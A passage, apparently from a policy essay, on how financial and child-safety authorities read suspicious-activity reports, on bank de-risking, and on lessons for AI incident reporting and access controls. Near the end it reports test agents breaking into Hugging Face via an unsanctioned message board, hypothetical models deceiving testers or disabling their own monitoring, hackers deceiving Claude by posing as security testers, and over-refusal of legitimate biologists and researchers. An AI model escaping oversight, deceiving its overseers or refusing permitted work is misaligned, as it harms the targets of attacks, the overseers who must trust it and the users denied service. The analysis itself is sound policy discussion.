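Suppose the owner of the moving company really is laundering money for a drug gang. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes several ways the SAR could reach an investigator. The FBI downloads the whole database and runs software over every report to look for new cases. If the FBI is already investigating the owner, another program, which searches the database monthly, will email the agent on the case. Teams of federal, state and local investigators also meet regularly in all 94 federal judicial districts to go through local SARs and assign the promising ones to an agency. Criminal investigators from the IRS, the US tax agency, take part in these teams, which seized assets worth $385.4 million between fiscal years 2023 and 2025 (IRS, 2026).

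A detective can also search for the owner's name, but only if their department has direct access to the database. More than 85 percent of federal law enforcement agencies had it, compared with 54 percent of state agencies and 1 percent of local ones, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. Other departments can ask for a search, but GAO estimated that few local agencies did so in 2018. A small-town detective might investigate the owner for a year without learning that the owner's bank had reported him.

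The number of searches is a poor guide to how much people read. Users of FinCEN's own search tool made only 2.5 million of the 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. The rest came from agencies' own systems, where one automated check can cover a long list of names.

### Germany's backlog

Germany's FIU has a harder job, because it assesses reports itself and passes the valuable ones to the police and prosecutors. In June 2017 the government moved it from the federal police to the customs service. Almost 30,000 unprocessed reports piled up, and some took six months to reach investigators. *German FIU Clears STR Backlog, Though Problems Persist* (Couvée) attributes the backlog to staff shortages and deficient software. According to The National, a senior detective called the unit the "biggest security disaster in post-war history." Britain's FIU had 52,000 unprocessed reports in the early 2000s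 and denied having a backlog, according to *German FIU overwhelmed by cases* (Hamblin, 2018).

Delay is especially harmful in Germany because a bank there must hold a suspicious payment while the FIU decides whether to stop it. If the FIU doesn't respond within three days, the bank may release the money. By August 2019 more than 46,000 reports were waiting, according to Freshfields' *Germany raids its own financial intelligence authority*. Reports that had waited for months could still help detectives, but it was too late to use them to stop the payments.

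The FIU turned to automatic sorting. Freshfields' *How the FIU's innovation and risk-based approach are tackling money laundering* (2022) reports that the unit's head, Christof Schulte, told a parliamentary committee in March 2022 that it had no backlog, and gave much of the credit to a new AI-led system. The unit had received more than 300,000 reports in 2021 and passed on about 44,000, or 15 percent. Many others ended up in an "information pool." Germany's data protection commissioner, the BfDI, noted that this pool held 282,584 reports by May 2020, and that it mixed reports the FIU considered to have no substantial value with reports the FIU had not processed.

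Nine months after Schulte's assurance, the government admitted to a backlog of 101,000 reports. Some were more than two years old, according to PYMNTS's *Backlog Forces Resignation of Germany's Anti-Money Laundering Head*, so they must already have been waiting when he spoke. Perhaps the FIU had treated a report as dealt with once the software gave it a low priority. The FIU hadn't told FATF about the backlog when FATF evaluated Germany's AML system. Schulte resigned on December 15, 2022, a week after the government confirmed this, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *German FIU chief resigns as SARs stack up*. The finance ministry said he left for personal reasons.

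Vedrenne reports in *Amid Deep Skepticism, German Officials Claim Success Against STR Backlog* that the government reassigned 120 employees to the backlog full time, and that the backlog fell below 38,000 reports in little more than a month. If those employees did all the work, each of them cleared about 525 reports, or roughly 20 every working day. In less than half an hour per report, an employee can decide that a report can wait but can rarely find out whether its subject is a criminal.

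### How many reports the authorities use

How often reports are used depends on what counts as use. *From Suspicion to Action* (2017), by Europol, the EU's police agency, examines how many reports led to further investigation in EU countries. For *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute asked large American banks how many of their 2017 SARs had brought a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. FinCEN can tell whether anyone has opened a SAR in its database. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) starts with the agency's criminal investigations rather than with the reports, and counts the investigations that involved a SAR, a cash report or a similar filing.

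| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that FBI software searches | 100% | GAO |
| SARs that law enforcement had reviewed by December 2019 | At least 60% | FinCEN, cited by GAO |
| EU reports that led to further investigation | About 10% | Europol |
| SARs that brought a follow-up inquiry to the bank | 4% at the median bank | Bank Policy Institute |
| IRS criminal investigations with a filing on the main subject | 88.6% | IRS |
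| IRS criminal investigations that began with a filing | 11.7% | IRS |

All of these measures are crude. Counting reviewed SARs can overstate their use, since a SAR counts as reviewed even if an agent closes it after ten seconds. The 4 percent figure can understate their use because it leaves out investigators who found everything they needed in the SAR and never called the bank. It also comes only from banks that track such calls. Hardy's *Suspicious Activity Reports Rarely Provide "Operational Value" to Law Enforcement Investigations* summarizes a 2017 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. In interviews for that study, current and former FIU heads consistently said that 80 to 90 percent of reports had no operational value to active investigations. Their estimate fits Europol's, but an old report may still become valuable in a later investigation.

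The European figure may well have fallen since 2017, because the number of reports has grown so much. The Dutch FIU alone received almost 3.5 million reports of unusual transactions in 2024, up from 2.3 million the year before (AML Intelligence, *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024*, 2025), and few police forces can have increased their investigations by half in a year.

Some rows of the table give a share of reports and others a share of investigations, which is why they seem to contradict each other. FBI data that FinCEN published for fiscal 2025 give both. Across five FBI programs, people under investigation appeared in about 20,000 SARs, or roughly 0.4 percent of the SARs filed that year. But the FBI could link SARs or cash reports to 48 percent of its active investigations of drug gangs and 39 percent of those into complex financial crime. Bank reports can therefore help with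 nearly half of an agency's cases even though the agency has no use for more than 99 percent of the reports.

### A failed alarm or a useful archive

*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, presents these figures as proof of failure. It estimates from earlier years that the IRS opened about 2,631 criminal investigations in 2025, and that bank reports started only about 275 of them. The 275 seems to cover only investigations that began with a SAR. Including cash reports and other filings would raise it to about 308. The estimate also leaves out every other agency. But even if other agencies together opened 20 times as many cases from SARs as the IRS did, fewer than one SAR in 800 would have started an investigation.

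Anthony argues that the law is based on the idea that crimes would go unnoticed unless banks reported them, but that most reports help only after the police have noticed a crime. If so, he thinks the police should get a warrant for the bank records they need. A former FinCEN director told him that the FBI had once described the data as a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address, and Anthony compares the data to a phone book.

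Ronald Pol made the broadest case against the system in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). He estimated that AML rules deprive criminals of less than 0.1 percent of their proceeds, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times as much as the authorities recover. Both estimates depend on a guess about how much money criminals make, but even if that guess were ten times too high, the first figure would still be below 1 percent. A more serious objection is that he measures success by the money recovered. A SAR that helps send a trafficker to prison adds nothing to Pol's total if the police never find the trafficker's money.

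Defenders say the reports become useful later, as a searchable archive. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of "pig butchering," in which overseas scammers befriend people online and persuade them to put money into fake investments. FinCEN found 33,904 reports of such scams filed from September 2023 to December 2025, describing about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A bank that sees one customer wire her savings to a stranger can't tell how large the scheme is or where other victims sent their money, but someone with all the reports has a much better chance. However, the $12.7 billion is what firms reported as suspicious, not what anyone recovered, and the analysis came up to three years after the payments it describes.

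GAO gives the archive better support. It surveyed investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies and estimated that 72 percent of those who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used bank reports in them. At least 74 percent of the people who used the reports said they had no other source, or none as efficient. This suggests that the reports often do more than a phone book could, but it doesn't refute Anthony, because a warrant is meant to be less efficient. Only 57 percent of the people GAO contacted responded, and those who liked the reports may have been more willing to answer.

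Investigators also have to be able to find the right reports. Among people who worked on drug trafficking cases, 74 percent used bank reports, compared with 27 percent of those who worked on human trafficking cases. Until 2018 the SAR form had no box for human trafficking, so investigators had no systematic way to find reports about it.

The IRS's 88.6 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Many honest restaurants appear in cash reports, so investigators may have learned nothing new from a report about a tax evader who owns a restaurant. The IRS also points to a 98 percent conviction rate in cases with a bank filing, but federal prosecutors win the great majority of their cases anyway.

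AML rules may also deter crime, which none of these figures can measure. Some criminals presumably keep cash in a warehouse, or never start a fraud, because they expect a bank to report them. Deterrence would require only that criminals believe someone might read the reports. Since nobody can count the criminals who were deterred, we don't know whether deterrence justifies the whole system or hardly any of it.

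An archive of reports is also a poor way to stop a payment. FinCEN stops payments through a separate program for victims of online fraud, which handled just 392 referrals in fiscal 2025. The victims reported losses of $362.6 million, and FinCEN's foreign partners froze half of that before the thieves could move it. A victim who calls the police has already established that a crime took place, so FinCEN can act without first screening thousands of innocent people.

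### Why banks hear so little back

"Typically, when a bank submits a SAR to FinCEN, the bank hears nothing more," the American Bankers Association complains. One reason is that FinCEN seldom knows what became of the report. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely don't record when they use SARs or whether the SARs affected a case. Congress has required the Justice Department to supply data on how useful the reports are, but GAO concluded that the department's statistics needed improvement. GAO had found as early as 1986 that the Treasury did not know how much agencies used the reports in their investigations.

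Secrecy makes it harder to track what SARs lead to. An investigator who reads the Ohio SAR may subpoena the moving company's bank records and give the prosecutor those records but not the SAR. If the case ends in a conviction two years later, the prosecutor may not know that it began with a report from the bank. Officials told GAO that, for this reason, prosecutors often have incomplete information about the use of SARs.

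Telling banks more also carries some risk. If the police told the Ohio bank that its report had started a drug investigation, the bank might close the owner's account and alert him. Police can avoid this by waiting until the case is over, or by telling banks which kinds of report have been useful without naming anyone. GAO found in 2019 that agencies were already giving some feedback of this sort, but not regularly, and not to most banks.

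Without feedback, banks judge a SAR by how well it is written. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* describes the usual standards as clear prose, correctly ticked boxes, and a narrative that covers who, what, where and why. A report can meet all of these standards and still be useless, because they don't measure whether it contains information investigators need, such as a phone number that might help solve a murder.

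The lack of feedback also wastes a lot of work. A later Bank Policy Institute survey found that the average SAR takes 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. If 4 percent of SARs lead to a follow-up inquiry, banks spend about 535 hours on SARs for each one that does. Some of the other 96 percent are useful too, but banks can't spend less time on the rest without knowing which ones are useful.

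In March 2025 the IRS (2025) announced CI-FIRST, a program in which its criminal investigators give banks more feedback on their reports. The American Bankers Association wants banks to be able to mark their most important SARs. That could help the teams that read them, as long as banks don't mark everything to be safe.

Software can now write suspicious activity reports (SARs), and a bank that can draft one in a minute has even less reason to leave a doubtful one unfiled. Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* quotes a specialist who expects a surge over the next two to four years, with AI agents producing more SARs but "not necessarily better" ones.

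### The CyberTipline

Technology companies already report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, the American clearinghouse that the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than four times the number of SARs that FinCEN received in fiscal 2025. Just over 300 companies submitted reports, and five of them accounted for more than three-quarters of the total.

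NCMEC does much more sorting than FinCEN. Software first compares each image or video with files that analysts have already labeled. Only 48 percent of the images and 28 percent of the videos in 2025 were unique, so this spares analysts from viewing much of the same abuse again. Analysts then review new files and add labels, such as a child's likely age, that help the police set priorities. NCMEC also works out where the offense seems to have happened and which police force should get the report. In 2025 it escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent, about one in 400.

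The police still receive far more reports than they can investigate in depth. NCMEC traced 1.9 million of the 2025 reports to individual US states, an average of more than 100 a day per state. Any of them could concern a child who is still being abused.

Some of the least useful reports came from AI companies. Amazon AI Services submitted more than 1.1 million, about 5 percent of the year's total, after an automated search of data for training AI models detected possible abuse images. NCMEC said none of these reports included actionable information about an offender or a victim. It now excludes Amazon's reports from its count of those involving generative AI. That leaves more than 400,000 for 2025, but in over half of them the companies gave too little information to show how anyone had used AI, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

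NCMEC also named 12 companies that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out of more than half of them the information needed to tell where the offense took place. The list included Amazon AI Services, X.AI, and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots. But NCMEC tells companies when their reports consistently lack substance, which FinCEN rarely does. In the first months of 2026, it saw significant improvements from Amazon AI Services and X.AI. Bad publicity or new software may also have helped, but the companies at least knew what was wrong with their reports.

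The number of reports NCMEC receives is a poor measure of harm. It fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC began to let companies bundle reports about the same viral material, according to Fight the New Drug, a campaign group. Counts of AI incidents would be just as sensitive to such rules, since a developer whose model deceives testers 500 times in one afternoon could file one report or 500.

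### Who would read reports about AI

Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review every incident report, but the bill appropriates no money for staff to do it. FinCEN has asked to increase its budget by $25 million for fiscal year 2027.

The number of staff needed depends on what "review" means. Suppose 30 developers each file ten reports a year. If an official spends an hour on each of the 300 reports, one person can finish in two months. If two specialists spend two weeks investigating each report, the office needs about 27 specialists. The specialists would have to understand how developers train and test models, so the office would be competing with the developers to hire them.

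One incident can easily take longer than that. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. An official who received only a short description of the break-in might never have learned about the message board.

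The bill requires a report to include only a short description of the incident, its date, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation, but until then a developer could comply with a report as uninformative as many of those sent to the CyberTipline.

The bill would also give the Under Secretary no power to subpoena documents or witnesses. If a developer reported that a model had escaped from a test environment and that its engineers had fixed the problem, the Under Secretary could ask for the logs, but the developer could refuse. For the very large developers, an IVO might already know more. For the others, the government might have to accept the developer's account. The lack of subpoena power would also make it harder for the Secretary of Commerce to show that a model is dangerous enough to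 suspend.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal body created in 2022 under an executive order, had similar limits, including no subpoena power, but it did complete one good investigation. In 2024, with Microsoft's cooperation, it published a detailed account of how hackers had broken into the company's email service. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board in January 2025, while it was investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. An AI office created by statute would be harder to abolish, but the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce choose the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, and a Secretary who disliked the work could leave the office mostly unstaffed.

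Existing AI laws send reports to offices with very different abilities. California's go to emergency planners, who know how to respond to wildfires but have little experience with models that deceive their testers. New York's will go to a financial regulator that has long employed examiners and knows how to question reluctant companies. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. If the FRONTIER Act overrode the state laws before the federal office had hired anyone, the United States could temporarily have fewer people reading incident reports than it does now.

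The number of reports could grow far beyond 300 if developers automated them, for example by connecting their monitoring software directly to the government's form so that every suspected loss of control generated a report. One automated search at Amazon produced 1.1 million reports. Germany's experience suggests that, faced with so many reports, the office would use its own software to decide which ones people read, and that an official might truthfully tell Congress there was no backlog.

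A national archive of police referrals would let a detective in Texas find a referral that OpenAI had made in Florida. But it would also hold the private conversations of many people who never meant to hurt anyone, and they wouldn't be able to correct what a company had written about them.

An archive of reports is easier to justify when the reports describe incidents involving AI models. A developer that sees a model disable its own monitoring once may assume it was a bug. An official with similar reports from three other developers would have reason to suspect a common cause, such as a popular training method, and could warn all four within a day. But the official would notice the pattern only if the developers had recorded the same details, including how they trained their models and what each model was trying to do when it disabled the monitoring.

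## Why firms drop risky customers, and where those customers go

After filing its report on the moving company, the bank in Ohio still has to decide whether to keep the customer. It can watch his account more closely or close it. It might also conclude that small cash businesses are more trouble than they are worth and stop serving all of them. Dropping or refusing whole classes of customers instead of assessing each one is called de-risking. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the US Treasury considers de-risking inconsistent with AML rules, under which banks are expected to analyze and manage each customer's risk individually.

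### Why honest small customers go first

Let *R* be the yearly profit from a customer before any AML costs, and let *K* be the yearly cost of checking that customer. As before, *p* is the probability that the customer is a criminal, and *E* is the fine the bank can expect if so. The bank drops the customer when

*R* < *K* + *p* × *E*

Suppose a bank has three customers: a corner shop and two remittance firms, which send migrants' money home to their families. The numbers in this example are invented.

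| | Corner shop | Small remittance firm | Large remittance firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before AML costs (*R*) | $2,000 | $15,000 | $600,000 |
| Cost of checking (*K*) | $100 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Chance of being criminal (*p*) | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |
| Expected fine if criminal (*E*) | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Profit after AML costs | $1,800 | −$15,000 | $320,000 |

The bank drops the small remittance firm and keeps the large one, although the large one is twice as likely to be criminal and could bring a fine ten times as big. Fines would have to rise to 2.6 times their current level before the bank dropped the large firm too.

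The bank has reason to drop the small firm even if the firm is honest. If its owner could prove that she had never laundered money, so that *p* was zero, the bank would still lose $5,000 a year on her because it would have to pay for the checks. It could charge her an extra $15,000, but an honest firm with thin margins might not be able to afford that, while a launderer might gladly pay it.

Cheaper checks would help her more. If AI agents could do most of the checking and cut *K* from $20,000 to $4,000, the bank would make $1,000 a year on her account and might keep it.

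### The retreat of correspondent banks

A bank in Samoa usually can't pay a supplier in Chicago directly. It keeps money in an account at an American bank, called a correspondent, which makes the payment for it. The correspondent earns little from such accounts and knows almost nothing about the people whose money passes through them, but it may have to pay a fine if one of those people is a criminal.

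*On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) counted the banks in each pair of countries that exchanged messages over SWIFT, the network that carries most banks' international payment messages. The total fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, and the number of country pairs with any direct link fell from 10,800 to 9,800. Figures from CPMI (2023), a committee of central banks, show that the decline continued and hit small island states hardest.

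| Region | Change in foreign correspondents, 2011–2022 |
|---|---|
| Melanesia | −63% |
| Caribbean | −52% |
| Africa | −34% |
| Asia | −30% |
| Northern America | −19% |

A country that loses correspondent banks doesn't necessarily lose business. Bangladesh lost 30 percent of its correspondents, yet the value of its payments quadrupled. Belize lost 54 percent, and the value of its payments fell by 30 percent. Rice and von Peter found that countries rarely lost access completely, since a payment can usually take a longer route through more banks. But the longer route may be slower and more expensive, and costs were higher in countries with fewer correspondents.

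### What the lost links did to exporters

The best evidence of harm comes from *Broken Relationships* by Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023). They found out when 23 banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey had lost correspondents, and mapped the banks' branches. They compared exporters in towns where at least one branch had lost a correspondent with exporters in towns where none had yet, pairing each affected firm with an unaffected one in the same country and industry with similar exports, assets and productivity. The final sample contained 23,751 firms in 706 towns and cities.

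In the year of the loss, affected firms became 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than the firms they were paired with. Two years later their exports were 53 percent lower, a figure that includes firms that had stopped exporting. They made up only part of the lost exports with domestic sales. After four years they employed about 12 percent fewer people than similar firms elsewhere. In the version due to appear in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues add that some firms closed.

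Many firms whose banks could no longer handle foreign payments apparently couldn't switch to another bank. In the average affected town, about 60 percent of branches had lost a correspondent bank.

The main worry with such a study is that the affected towns were already declining. The researchers found no sign of this with their main method. With a second method, they found a small difference before the loss, but it favored the affected firms. The long-run estimates are less certain than the early ones. By the main method, affected firms were 35 percentage points less likely to export after four years, while a simpler regression covering all the years gives about 11 points for a firm whose competitors kept their links. Both estimates show clear harm, but they are too far apart to establish its size.

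### How much of the decline AML rules caused

Banks said AML rules made them drop risky customers, and many officials came to agree. Nance and Tsingou's *Blame Game* argues that this was mostly an excuse. It says big banks had decided after the 2008 financial crisis to concentrate on more profitable markets, and that blaming regulation helped them get it loosened. FATF had made a milder form of this argument in 2014, when it listed profitability, other banking rules and post-crisis anxiety among the possible causes.

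Nance and Tsingou cite a World Bank survey from 2014–15 in which 95 percent of large international banks named AML concerns as a cause of the retreat, compared with 48 percent of banking authorities and 19 percent of local and regional banks. They write that "large international banks blame AML; almost everyone else blames large international banks." They also point out that the decline began before the biggest fines, and that by 2016 AML violations accounted for only 16 percent of total fines for bank misconduct. More recent data show a larger share.

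Borchert and colleagues surveyed 91 local banks in 28 economies in 2019. Asked why correspondent banks had withdrawn, 37 percent said there was too little business to justify the cost of extra customer checks, and 32 percent blamed stricter enforcement of AML rules. Only 3 percent mentioned lower demand from their own customers.

These surveys can't settle the dispute, because low profits and AML costs are often the same explanation. In the example above, the bank drops the small remittance firm because *R* is less than *K* + *p* × *E*. A manager could truthfully call that a business decision or blame it on regulation. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether the bank would have kept the customer if following the rules had cost less.

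Rice and von Peter found that countries which FATF repeatedly listed as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondent banks than other countries did, after allowing for growth and trade. But nearly every country lost some, including Austria, Denmark and Finland. AML rules therefore seem to explain much of the difference between countries, but less of the overall decline.

Sanctions also caused some of the retreat that people often attribute to AML rules. Borchert and colleagues describe the American fine of $8.9 billion against the French bank BNP Paribas in June 2014 as the shock that sped up the retreat. The previous record was $1.9 billion, and BNP had set aside only $1.1 billion. The fine was for handling payments for Sudan, Cuba and Iran in violation of sanctions, not for failing to catch money launderers.

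### Remittance firms and charities

According to Thomson Reuters, after the September 2001 attacks banks first turned away from embassies, charities and money services businesses, which include remittance firms. In 2018 GAO reported on interviews with 12 remittance firms that served Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and especially Somalia. All 12 had lost bank accounts or faced restrictions on them in the previous decade.

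Yet Nance and Tsingou note that the global average cost of a remittance fell from 9 percent of the amount sent in 2011 to 6.9 percent in 2019, while the total amount sent kept rising. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the cost rose from 5.9 percent in 2017 to 6.3 percent in 2018. The global decline counts against the direst predictions about de-risking, but the average is little guide to conditions in Somalia, and prices might have fallen faster if small firms had kept their accounts.

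Charities that work in war zones have a similar problem. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, which represents nonprofits, two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers and higher fees were common, but only about 6 percent reported a closed account, so counting closures misses most of the harm. A delayed transfer can matter a great deal after an earthquake, and the U.S. Treasury (2023) acknowledged that de-risking prevents some humanitarian aid and disaster relief from getting through.

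In April 2023 the Treasury published a strategy on de-risking, as Congress had ordered. It said the worst affected were small and medium-sized money services businesses, charities working in dangerous countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through their correspondents. The Treasury called profitability the main factor in banks' decisions. *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023), written by lawyers for Consumer Finance Monitor, found the analysis of causes weak but some of the proposed steps worthwhile.

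The proposals included training examiners and finding ways for banks to give charities and money services businesses longer notice before closing their accounts, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023). Longer notice would give a charity more time to look for another bank, but the next bank might also refuse the charity because serving it would still be unprofitable.

### The 2025 order on fair banking

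President Trump made a different complaint about closed accounts in an August 2025 executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025). He accused banks of dropping people for their political or religious beliefs, and regulators of encouraging it. He gave regulators 180 days to stop using "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will make a bank look bad, in ways that could lead to such closures. Regulators also had 120 days to look for banks whose policies encouraged such closures, and could fine those that had broken the law.

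In September 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, warned that political debanking could count against a bank that wanted to open branches or merge, according to Woods Rogers' *“Fair Banking” Executive Order Directs Federal Regulators to Address Debanking* (2025). In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a joint rule, announced in OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). The rule bars both agencies from criticizing a bank over reputation risk or encouraging it to close an account because of a customer's views. The Federal Reserve dropped reputation risk from its examinations in June 2025 and proposed a similar rule in February 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026).

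In October 2026 the OCC reported that the nine largest national banks had used reputation risk policies to deny customers services because of their views or lawful activities, according to Compliance Week's *OCC report on ‘debanking’ at nine largest US banks* (2026). Experts interviewed for Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) suspected political motives behind the report and argued that reputation risk is real. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has promised to act against discriminatory debanking, but Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* questions whether the bureau has the authority.

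None of this helps the small remittance firm much. The order in effect adds a penalty for dropping a customer, but only if the reason is political, religious or otherwise unlawful. A bank that drops a remittance firm because checking it costs $20,000 a year can show that its reason was financial.

Changes to the AML rules themselves could matter more. According to Morrison Foerster, under 2026 proposals from FinCEN and the bank supervisors, supervisors would focus more on "significant or systemic" failures and less on isolated or technical ones. That would lower *E*. But banks would also have to focus on higher-risk customers, which could raise *K* for the firms they already avoid.

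### Where dropped customers go

Nine of the 12 remittance firms in GAO's study had turned to moving money outside the banking system, such as by cash courier. In the Charity & Security Network's survey, 42 percent of nonprofits said they carried cash when they couldn't use banks. Cash is easier to steal and harder to trace than a wire transfer, so the police learn less about these payments than they did when the money went through banks.

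Other customers find a new bank. *How the withdrawal of global correspondent banks hurts Emerging Europe* (Borchert, de Haas and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 93 local banks and found that they had partly replaced their lost correspondents with Russian and Austrian ones. In 2022, Western sanctions imposed after the invasion of Ukraine created a new problem for any bank that relied on a large Russian correspondent.

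A customer dropped by one bank may move to a less careful one. The Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank handled about €200 billion for foreign customers between 2007 and 2015, much of it suspicious. The branch needed correspondent banks to make payments in dollars. JPMorgan protected itself by ending this service in 2013, but Deutsche Bank and Bank of America kept processing the branch's dollar payments for about two more years.

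Suppose a careful bank serves 100 remittance firms, two of which launder money. If it catches 60 percent of launderers, it will catch 1.2 of them on average. If it instead drops all 100 firms and they move to a bank that catches 20 percent, only 0.4 will be caught on average. More launderers escape and 98 honest firms have had to move, yet the first bank now has a clean record in remittances. This adds to the problem Gao and colleagues described, in which criminals seek out lax banks on their own.

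### Banks that compare notes

A bank that closes a suspicious account normally can't send the SAR to the next bank as a warning, because SARs are secret, but it may be able to share the facts behind it. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American financial institutions exchange information about possible money laundering or terrorist financing and protects them from lawsuits if they follow the rules, which include registering with FinCEN first. Sharing is voluntary, and a bank that answers another bank's question has to do the work of looking up the answer, while the other bank gets most of the benefit.

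Singapore's central bank built a shared platform called COSMIC, which opened in April 2024 with six large banks. It covers misuse of shell companies, misuse of trade finance, and payments that help countries acquire weapons of mass destruction. A bank can share a business customer's details only if the customer shows enough warning signs. It can then ask another bank for information, send information without being asked, or post an alert to all six. A bank can't drop a customer solely because of what it reads on COSMIC, and it has to give the customer a chance to explain.

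In 2020, five Dutch banks founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland to search their business customers' payments together, using pseudonyms in place of names. A company that passed money through accounts at three banks might look odd only to someone who could see all three. The Dutch privacy regulator objected to a bill that would have extended such joint monitoring, warning of mass surveillance by banks. A new EU regulation then limited this kind of sharing largely to higher-risk customers, which defeated much of the venture's purpose, because the search was supposed to find customers whom no bank yet considered risky. In 2024 the banks decided to wind the venture down.

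Banks that tell each other which customers they have dropped can stop criminals from moving to another bank, but they also spread mistakes. Suppose a bank drops 100 customers, four of whom are criminals. If it tells every other bank and they refuse all 100, the 96 who aren't criminals can't get an account either. Pavlidis and colleagues argue that automated screening makes such exclusion harder to challenge, because a customer may be flagged for patterns in data from several countries rather than for anything specific they did. The customer can't see those data, and the law often forbids the bank to discuss them.

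American regulators tried to make banks less secretive with a joint statement in September 2026 on discussing fraud with customers. It gave examples of what a bank may do, such as telling a customer that it restricted or closed an account because of suspected fraud, or asking where money came from or what a payment was for. The bank in Ohio could therefore tell its customer that the three cash deposits worried it, and he could show it the receipts from the landlord. However, the statement changed no rule and no bank has to explain itself, so a cautious bank may still say nothing.

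### Biologists, security researchers and chatbots

An AI company has more ways to drop a customer than a bank does. It can ban the user, refuse certain questions or switch the user to a weaker model. Biologists who study dangerous viruses and security researchers who look for flaws in software are in the same position as small remittance firms, because their ordinary work resembles preparation for a crime.

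Suppose an AI company makes $100 a year from a biologist's subscription, and confirming where she works and why she is asking about a virus would cost $150 of an expert's time. It is cheaper to let software refuse her question. A drug company with a $2 million contract, however, is worth several days of checking.

Developers have made such refusals much rarer. In early 2025, Anthropic tested software that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The software cut the success rate of 10,000 attempts to trick the model from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and increased refusals in a sample of ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, the company described a newer version that refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests.

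The rate for biologists may be much higher than those averages. If all the refusals fell on the 1 percent of requests that concerned biology, the software would refuse one in 20 of those. A company would have to measure wrongful refusals among biologists separately, just as a bank would have to count account closures among remittance firms rather than among all its customers.

AI companies have tried to assess these users individually through verified-access programs. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it offered a less restricted version to vetted institutions in biodefense and the life sciences. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, through which security researchers can verify their identity and companies can apply for a whole team. OpenAI acknowledged that its software might mistake legitimate security work for an attack and switch the user to an older model. Users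 who were switched had to go through verification to get the newer model back.

A company can't take users' word for who they are. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defenses. Checking identity makes that lie harder to tell, but a verified user can still be malicious or lose control of an account to someone who is.

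These programs may still favor the customers who are cheapest to check. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, from the general public. It gave access to large companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organizations that maintain important software. That gave defenders a head start, which seems sensible. But a skilled researcher working alone in Lagos could not get access, and checking her would have cost a company more than she could pay.

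Other restrictions exclude a whole class of customers, whatever each customer does. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't support, including China. It cited national security, so cost was not its only reason, but the rule excludes a Chinese-owned accounting firm in Singapore as well as a military contractor. Egan and Heim opposed a similar blanket ban on renting chips to Chinese customers and preferred targeted limits. They warned that under a blanket ban China would build its own capacity or find access elsewhere.

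Refused users can move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In December 2025, OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of OpenRouter's traffic. Open-weight models handled about a third of it, and more than half of that third was role-play, which commercial models often restrict. This may partly reflect users moving after refusals, but open-weight models are also cheaper, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical users. The study also provides little information about biologists or security researchers, for whom the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

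If they do move, the original company can no longer see what they are doing, because someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no chats for a reviewer to read. They can often remove the model's safeguards too. The refusal may still be worthwhile if the open model is much weaker, because a would-be attacker gets worse help. But if the open model is nearly as good, the company has mainly lost its chance to notice the attacker, and has annoyed many honest researchers.

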